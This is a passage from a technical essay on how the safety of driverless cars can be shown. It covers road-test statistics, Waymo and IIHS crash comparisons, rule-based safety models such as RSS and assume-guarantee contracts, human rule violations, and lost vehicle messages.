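Cheng and colleagues ran into the third problem with scenario optimisation, which draws a region around all the matching trajectories and calculates δ from the number of matches. They estimated that 40,000 matches would give a δ of about 10⁻⁴, but particular situations in the motorway data had only enough matches to give values between 0.02 and 0.41. The regions were reliable, since about 5% of test trajectories fell outside them and the method allowed 14%, but these values of δ were far too large for driving.

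Generative networks can produce as many random examples of what a driver might do next as computing time allows. Cheng and colleagues calculate that checking a plan against 10⁸ examples would take 5 million seconds at 0.05 s each. Faster computers could reduce that time, but the examples would still come from the network rather than the road. If the network has never learned that drivers occasionally reverse on a motorway, even a billion examples won't include a driver doing so.

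### Testing the whole car

A designer could skip the predictions and count how often the finished car fails. Suppose each 10-second window fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n windows without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n, since ln 20 ≈ 3. If the car drives n windows without a failure, she can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

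To show that p is at most 10⁻⁸, the car has to complete 300 million windows without a failure. That is about 830,000 hours, or 42 million km at 50 km/h. If it fails once, the requirement rises to about 66 million km.

This is tens of thousands of times less than a trillion kilometres because the test estimates only one number for the whole car, while a prediction method has to give the right region for each situation. A wrong prediction also doesn't usually cause a crash, because the other driver may swerve or brake, or the car may brake in time. Road test results take these reactions into account, whereas a proof based only on the predicted region has to treat every path outside it as a possible collision.

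The result applies only to the software that was tested, under the conditions in which it drove. The trials must also be independent, which is doubtful when thousands of cars run the same software. If a city introduces a new kind of roadworks sign and every car misreads it, the failures will happen together, and nobody could have predicted them from the cars' earlier clean record.

### What driverless cars have recorded so far

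Waymo reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is about ten times the 42 million km in the calculation above, but less than a two-thousandth of a trillion km. At its average pace since the end of 2024, the fleet would take more than 4,000 years to reach a trillion km.

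Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also corrects the human injury figures for unreported crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault. Most of these methods come from Waymo's own research, including a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles.

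The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, provides an outside check. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Automated and human-driven cars are difficult to compare fairly for those years. Until NHTSA raised the threshold in June 2025, companies had to report even a scratched bumper on an automated car, while people often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. After removing duplicates and incidents that didn't belong in the study, they had 736 cases from several companies, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 159 of them.

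Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower (95% interval 60–75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Only Waymo had published enough mileage for this calculation, so the result covers only Waymo's cars.

The table converts the rates from both sources into probabilities per 10 seconds, assuming an average speed of 50 km/h. A lower speed would make all the probabilities smaller.

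| Event | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per 10 s | Waymo, per 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash worth reporting to the police (Teoh and colleagues) | 4.06 | 1.28 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Crash with any injury (Waymo) | 3.77 | 0.67 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Crash with an airbag deployed (Waymo) | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Crash with a serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

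The cars miss the 10⁻⁸ target if any injury counts as a failure, but meet it if only serious injuries and deaths count. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 at the human rate. The upper end of the 95% interval for three events corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per 10 seconds. The true number of such crashes could be higher, because Waymo leaves a case out of this category if it can't obtain the police report in time.

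The human figures are less certain than they look. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. The gap arises partly because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes, and partly because it focuses on the busy streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. The rate for Waymo's cars is 0.67 in Waymo's analysis and 0.31 in the other, because Teoh and colleagues left out the most minor incidents. Both methods find that Waymo's cars have a lower rate than human drivers, but the reduction is 90% by Waymo's method and about 75% by the other.

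Empty cars also lower the injury rates, since nobody inside can be hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that crashes that deploy an airbag, which don't depend on whether its car has passengers, have fallen by about as much as injuries.

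The data are still too limited to support a claim about deaths alone. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so cars only as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Waymo does not yet publish a separate rate for deaths because it doesn't have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

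### What the average leaves out

Like a limit on expected cost, an average failure probability of 10⁻⁸ allows a much higher risk in a rare situation. Suppose one window in 100,000 involves passing a queue of cars outside a school. A test of 300 million windows with no failures then includes 3,000 of these passages, and the 3/n rule can bound the probability of failure in each passage no lower than 0.001. If the car fails nowhere else, a risk of 0.001 per passage gives an average of 10⁻⁸.

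The published crash rates become less precise when they are split by type of road user. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit one pedestrian, which is about a quarter of the human rate per mile, but the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 1.69 times the human rate. They had three crashes with cyclists, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The larger Waymo data set gives a more precise estimate for pedestrians, with 7 injury crashes where the human rate would have produced 93. Seven crashes are still too few to show how well the car handles a child who runs out from behind an SUV. The Santa Monica crash adds one to Waymo's count of about 180 injury crashes, and the overall rate would be almost the same even if the car had passed every school queue too fast.

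Some situations are missing from the data, such as freeway driving in Waymo's comparison, which covers only surface streets. tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction zones. NHTSA's data showed no Waymo crashes in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so crash data alone gave no reason to expect the pause. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites a similar criticism from Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, that aggregate dashboards can understate edge cases.

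Strictly, n in the 3/n bound restarts from zero with every software release. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few for precise estimates, and says it uses separate methods to decide whether each new release is ready. At its recent average pace, the fleet would need about nine weeks to drive 42 million km. At the current rate of serious injuries, it would have about a 75% chance of covering that distance without one. A fleet of this size could therefore conceivably repeat the test for major releases if the company didn't change the software in the meantime, but it would have to put each release on the road before it had the result.

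Simulation avoids that problem and can make dangerous events more common. Suppose a reckless cut-in happens once in a million windows. A simulator can include one in half of its runs and multiply each resulting crash by 2 × 10⁻⁶, the ratio of the real frequency to the simulated one. This technique, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. But the designer has to know how often such cut-ins happen and how the other drivers behave during them. If the real frequency is one in 100,000, the estimated crash risk is ten times too low. The simulator therefore relies on the same probabilities of rare behaviour that the motorway models got wrong.

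### Multiplying small probabilities

Engineers rarely require one component to fail with a probability as low as 10⁻⁸. They usually combine several components so that the system fails only if all of them do. If two components each fail with probability 10⁻⁴, and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 10⁻⁸. Establishing the 10⁻⁴ figure takes about 30,000 trials without a failure for each component, while establishing 10⁻⁸ by testing the whole system would take about 300 million.

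Cheng and colleagues accept this argument for sensors, where they consider independence a fair assumption, but not for predictions of human behaviour. Two networks with different designs may still make the same mistake when a person does something rarely recorded.

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves unusual behaviour, and each of two predictors fails in half of these encounters and never otherwise. Each predictor's failure rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two rates, which assumes they fail independently, gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, well below the target. But both predictors face the same unusual encounters. Even if their failures are independent within those encounters, they fail together in a quarter of them, so the real rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. If they had learned from the same recordings, they would probably fail together more often, and the rate could approach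 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Sensor failures are not always independent either. A van can hide a child from both the camera and the laser scanner, and thick fog impairs both. Independence is also hard to confirm by testing. Showing directly that two components fail together with probability at most 10⁻⁸ takes the same 300 million trials that redundancy was meant to avoid. With less data, a designer has to examine what makes each component fail and argue that they share no important cause.

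That argument is easier to make for components that work in different ways. A worst-case filter doesn't predict what people will probably do, so it still works when a pedestrian behaves unusually, as long as she moves no faster than the filter assumes. Its failures come from other causes, such as wet roads or worn brakes. But the filter has to assume some limit on what people can do, and if that limit includes everything physically possible, the car may be unable to move. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose narrowing the limit with rules of conduct that road users must obey. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021) develops this approach into a framework with responsibilities learned from data.

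## Can rules of conduct replace knowledge of other agents?

A rule of conduct specifies what a road user must not do, such as pulling out in front of a car that has no room to brake. If a designer can prove that her car never collides with anyone who follows the rules, she doesn't have to estimate what each person intends or how likely each manoeuvre is, but she still has to find out how often people follow the rules.

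### A contract for merging

An assume-guarantee contract pairs a promise with the assumption it depends on. Suppose an automated car is joining a motorway from a slip road, and a driver in the near lane slows to signal that she will yield. She promises not to speed up again. The automated car promises to enter only after such a signal and to leave her room to brake. Each party makes its promise on the assumption that the other will keep theirs.

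The contract lets the automated car merge into a shorter gap. At 20 m/s, the driver covers 80 m during a 4 s merge if she holds her speed, but 104 m if she accelerates at 3 m/s². Without her promise not to accelerate, the automated car would need a gap 24 m longer.

The two promises depend on each other, which looks circular. The usual proof avoids the circularity by induction over time. If both parties have kept their promises so far, each can keep its own for one more step. The proof guarantees that no collision will happen as long as both parties keep the contract, but it doesn't give the probability that one of them will break it.

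### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known set of such rules, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS starts from the fact that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent neighbouring cars from swerving into it. A car that avoided every such position could not drive in ordinary traffic. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident and compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

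The basic rule concerns the distance to the car in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes at the highest rate the rule assumes, b_max, and stops after v_f²/(2b_max), where v_f is its speed. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes a reaction time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a in the meantime. It then brakes at b_min or harder. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

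or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows down faster and the gap only shrinks, so it is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

The table shows the gap for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a = 2 m/s² and b_min = 6 m/s².

| Reaction time ρ | Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Required gap |
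|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 48 m |
| 0.5 s | 10 m/s² | 38 m |
| 0.5 s | Stops instantly | 69 m |

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to start braking within the reaction time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than an assumed maximum, b_max. If the rear car keeps a gap of 30 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², the rear car could hit it at almost 10 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

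A car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and follow the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rule never requires a car to speed up. If the rule required a car to accelerate away from another closing in from behind, that car might have to brake for the one in front at the same moment.

### Hidden areas and accidents without a culprit

RSS requires a car to allow for a road user at any hidden position and at any speed, except in what RSS calls unreasonable situations. The car may assume that hidden road users stay within speed limits set for that place, much like the bounds on hidden vehicles described earlier. It may also assume that no hidden situation exists that could arise only if someone had already broken the rules. In return, it must keep to the speed limits itself where others cannot see it.

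The assumed speed limits also apply to a child hidden behind a parked car. In the Santa Monica example, a car that left a sideways gap of 2 m could pass at only 1 m/s, because a child might run out at 3 m/s. If the rules let the car assume that hidden pedestrians move sideways at no more than 1 m/s, it could pass at 9 m/s, which is faster than the taxi was going. It could then still hit a child who ran out at 3 m/s, but under RSS it would not be responsible for failing to anticipate her.

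The second exception can produce an accident for which nobody involved is responsible. Suppose one car is following another at a safe distance on a motorway. The front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the rear car has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. The rules allowed the rear car to rely on the front car keeping a safe distance from anything ahead. The front car broke that rule but wasn't part of the collision. Without this exception, a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay at least 45 m behind the car ahead, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that drivers often keep much less.

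They also prove that no collisions can occur if all road users follow the rules, including the rule for hidden areas. In the example, the front car would have braked in time. The proof uses induction on the distance between two road users to show that each behaves as if it could see the other. However, the published proof covers only cases where another road user blocks the view, while the paper's examples include buildings and fences.

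### Preserving everyone's backup plan

RSS does not guarantee that traffic keeps moving. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) designed a protocol for automated cars on a grid of streets and proved both that it is safe and that traffic keeps moving. Every car has a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until it stops. A car may take an action only if the action causes no collision and leaves every car, including itself, with a safe backup plan. If all cars start with safe backup plans, they still have them after every step, so they never collide.

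Cars further ahead choose first. A car whose intended lane change conflicts with another car's intended move sends that car a request. Each car counts the steps since it last made progress, and the car with the higher count gets priority. If the car that receives the request has the lower count, it has to brake.

The safety proof would still hold if every car stopped forever, so Cai and colleagues separately prove liveness, meaning that every car eventually reaches its destination. The main obstacle is a ring of cars around a block, each waiting for the one in front. They rule this out by limiting the number of cars in the whole network. If the smallest loop has 40 grid cells outside the junctions, the theorem covers at most 38 cars.

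In 100 simulations of each of three road layouts, there were no collisions, and no deadlocks even with more cars than the theorem allows. After 250 steps, an average of 77% of cars had reached their destinations on a straight road, 36% on a small grid of blocks and 43% on a large one. New cars kept entering during the runs, so some of the rest had only just set off. The proofs assume that cars have perfect information about nearby cars, that every junction has traffic lights, and that roads have no more than two lanes in each direction. They leave out pedestrians and cyclists and, like the shields for several robots, require every vehicle to follow the protocol.

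### Contracts with learned terms

A designer can't give human drivers a protocol, but she can base a contract on what they normally do. Cheng argues for this with an example in which two cars each choose among three actions and crash if they choose the same one. If other drivers took each of two actions fairly often in past data, a planner that requires more than 80% safety must always choose the third. It then gives way even when the other driver should. Cheng objects that purely probabilistic planning places no responsibility on the other driver.

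His contracts combine learned and imposed parts. A program learns two sets of actions from recordings of drivers at similar positions and speeds. The expected set is the smallest that contains a driver's next action with probability above one half. The reasonable set is the smallest that contains it with probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε. The program only has to classify actions, which is easier than estimating how probable each one is.

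The designer sets rules for what each kind of driver may do. A "distracted" driver, who pays no attention to the automated car, must take only expected actions, while an "aggressive" one may do anything reasonable. A "yielding" driver is limited to certain reasonable actions, and an "adversarial" one may do anything physically possible. Drivers can change category without warning, but the action that reveals the change must not conflict with any reasonable action of the automated car. For example, a driver may suddenly start pushing into a gap, as long as the automated car still has time to react.

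The automated car keeps a list of the categories that fit each driver's behaviour so far. It plans a path that avoids everything those categories allow, and brakes if it finds none. By the theorem, with probability 1 − δ, the car collides only with a driver who breaks the contract. δ is the chance that the recordings give the wrong sets, not the chance that a driver does something rare. The proof applies δ at each step, so the total chance of error over a long drive could be much larger than δ. The proof also assumes that every driver starts out distracted or yielding, and that braking is always safe with respect to human drivers, which may be untrue if a driver is close behind.

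Cheng tested the planner in 100 simulated motorway trials with two to nine cars. The cars never collided, and they reached their target lanes more than 90% of the time. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, the upper bound on the probability of a collision is about 3% per trial. All the cars ran his planner, so the trials show that cars following the contract can negotiate lane changes, but not that human drivers would follow it.

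### What happens when people break the rules

Recordings of real traffic suggest that many drivers wouldn't keep to a strict contract. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that drivers in German data kept less than the safe distance about 8% of the time. In both German and Chinese data, roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind.

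*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) covers 14.3 million data points from Waymo's recordings. Just over half of the drivers strictly kept the safety distance, and large violations were rare. Perception errors in the recordings also affect the results.

Violations can be more common at junctions. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a set of drone recordings from Chinese cities, reports a red-light running rate of 18% for motor vehicles at one junction in Chongqing and 42% for bicycles and other non-motorised vehicles in Tianjin. These rates were measured at the stop line, so they may include vehicles that stopped just beyond it.

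How a driver's violation affects a safety proof depends on which rule the driver breaks. If someone follows an automated car too closely, the proof can still guarantee that the car won't hit the vehicle in front, but the car can't prevent the driver behind from hitting it. If someone runs a red light, the assumption that let the automated car enter the junction is false. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that nearly all of the collision events it describes involved a rule violation or another driving error by someone else. A guarantee that covers only compliant road users may therefore exclude most of the situations in which a careful automated car is hit.

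A designer can respond by loosening the contract until nearly everyone meets it. In the following-distance example, assuming that the front car may brake at up to 10 m/s², about the limit of its tyres, adds 8 m to the gap but makes the contract hard to break. But no physical limit stops people from running red lights. A contract that allowed for red-light running would require the automated car to treat a green light almost like a give-way sign.

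The designer also has to measure how often people break even the loose terms. Showing that dangerous breaches are rare enough to meet the 10⁻⁸ target would take as much driving as the whole-car test in the previous section.

Another response is to monitor for breaches and react to them. In RSS, when another driver fails to respond properly, the automated car has to take evasive action if it can do so without breaking its duties to others. It predicts the other car's path by assuming that the other car will keep braking or accelerating at its current rate. In Cheng's method, when a driver does something unexpected, the automated car reclassifies her into a category that allows for more actions, and so leaves her more room.

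How much a monitor for rule violations helps depends on how early it can confirm them. A car approaching a red light at 14 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 16 m to stop. Its driver can still obey the light until the car is closer than that, so a monitor can confirm the violation only about 1.2 s before the car crosses the line. An automated car entering the junction at 10 m/s, with the same brakes and a reaction time of 0.5 s, needs 2.2 s to stop, which is longer than the warning. It could slow down for every car that approaches unusually fast, but it would then often slow down for drivers who were about to brake.

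### A standard for reasonable assumptions

If each company assumed its own limits on how other road users may behave, a regulator would find it hard to compare their safety claims. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses this with a minimum list of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers have to consider in their safety models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation from shortly before the standard was published, asks whether a car should allow for other road users suddenly jumping sideways into the road. It presents the standard as technology-neutral guidance for governments and industry.

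A companion standard, IEEE 3321, describes how to set values for these assumptions in a particular situation and update them as it develops. A value that is reasonable on a motorway may be far too optimistic outside a school. The standard also covers how to validate the chosen values by analysing the safety model's output (IEEE, 2024). This makes the choices easier to inspect, but it can't guarantee that people will behave as assumed.

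### When a message is lost or false

Vehicles that exchange messages don't have to guess each other's intentions. In *Rules of the Road*, they send requests, progress counts and intended actions, and the proofs assume that all of these arrive correctly. If a request to change lanes is lost, the car that should brake for it may not, and a lane change that depends on that braking could end in a collision. A car that reports a false intention can also cause a collision. If a car exaggerates its progress count to everyone, the others keep braking for it, which mainly undermines the proof that they eventually reach their destinations.

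The effect of losing a message depends on what the receiver does without it. If a merging car enters only after receiving a message that the other driver will yield, a lost message makes it wait, while a false one brings it into the path of a car that may be speeding up. The merging car can check the message by watching whether the other car slows down, but this takes time and loses part of the benefit of the message.

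Losing a warning is more dangerous. Suppose a car receives a radio message as soon as the car in front brakes, which reduces its reaction time from 0.5 s to 0.1 s. With the values in the first row of the table, the required gap shrinks from 30 m to 16 m. If the message is lost and the rear car has to rely on its own sensors, it could hit the front car at a relative speed of about 9 m/s. Designers can make the car fall further back when regular messages stop arriving, but the first message it misses may be the braking warning.

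### Actions that reveal an agent's state

Agents can also communicate through their movements. For example, a car that brakes suddenly can warn drivers behind it of an obstacle. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026), in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, trained a policy to make an agent's state easier to infer from its actions. In their simulation, a small fixed-wing aircraft had to stay close to a target on the ground. An observer started with a rough estimate of the aircraft's position and velocity relative to the target, then tried to work them out from the aircraft's steering commands alone.

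With ordinary training, the aircraft flies to the target and circles it at a nearly constant bank angle. The steering command is almost the same everywhere on the circle, so an observer can infer little from it about the aircraft's position. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird therefore added a reward for keeping the observer's error small. The observer used a Kalman filter, which predicts the next command from its current estimate and corrects the estimate when the actual command differs.

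The two policies were compared in 14,500 simulated flights of 200 s each. The last row of the table gives the score for staying near the target.

| | Ordinary policy | State-revealing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean position error at the end | 274 m | 12 m |
| Mean error, without the ordinary policy's worst failures | 22 m | 12 m |
| Flights with a final error below 10 m | about 60% | about 90% |
| Task score at the 80th percentile | 80.1 | 79.1 |

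In 32% of flights with the ordinary policy, the observer's estimate drifted far outside the training area. These were the worst failures, and the extra reward made them rare while hardly affecting the task score. The aircraft still flew roughly in a circle, centred slightly to one side of the target.

The observer needed about 50 s of circling, or two laps, before it could determine the aircraft's full state from the commands. That may be acceptable for drones on a long survey, but it is far too slow for a junction. The observer was also overconfident. In one sample flight with the state-revealing policy, the position error was within one standard deviation of the estimate only about a third of the time, compared with about two thirds for a calibrated estimate with normally distributed errors. A second drone that used the observer's uncertainty estimate as its safety margin would come too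 close.

The study simulated a single aircraft and did not test lost or false signals. The observer received every command exactly and used the aircraft's true dynamics and policy. If it missed some commands, it would have less information to correct its position estimate. If the aircraft's owner changed the policy without updating the observer, the observer would misinterpret the commands. Repeated large differences between the predicted and actual commands could reveal such a change, but the position estimate might already be wrong by then.
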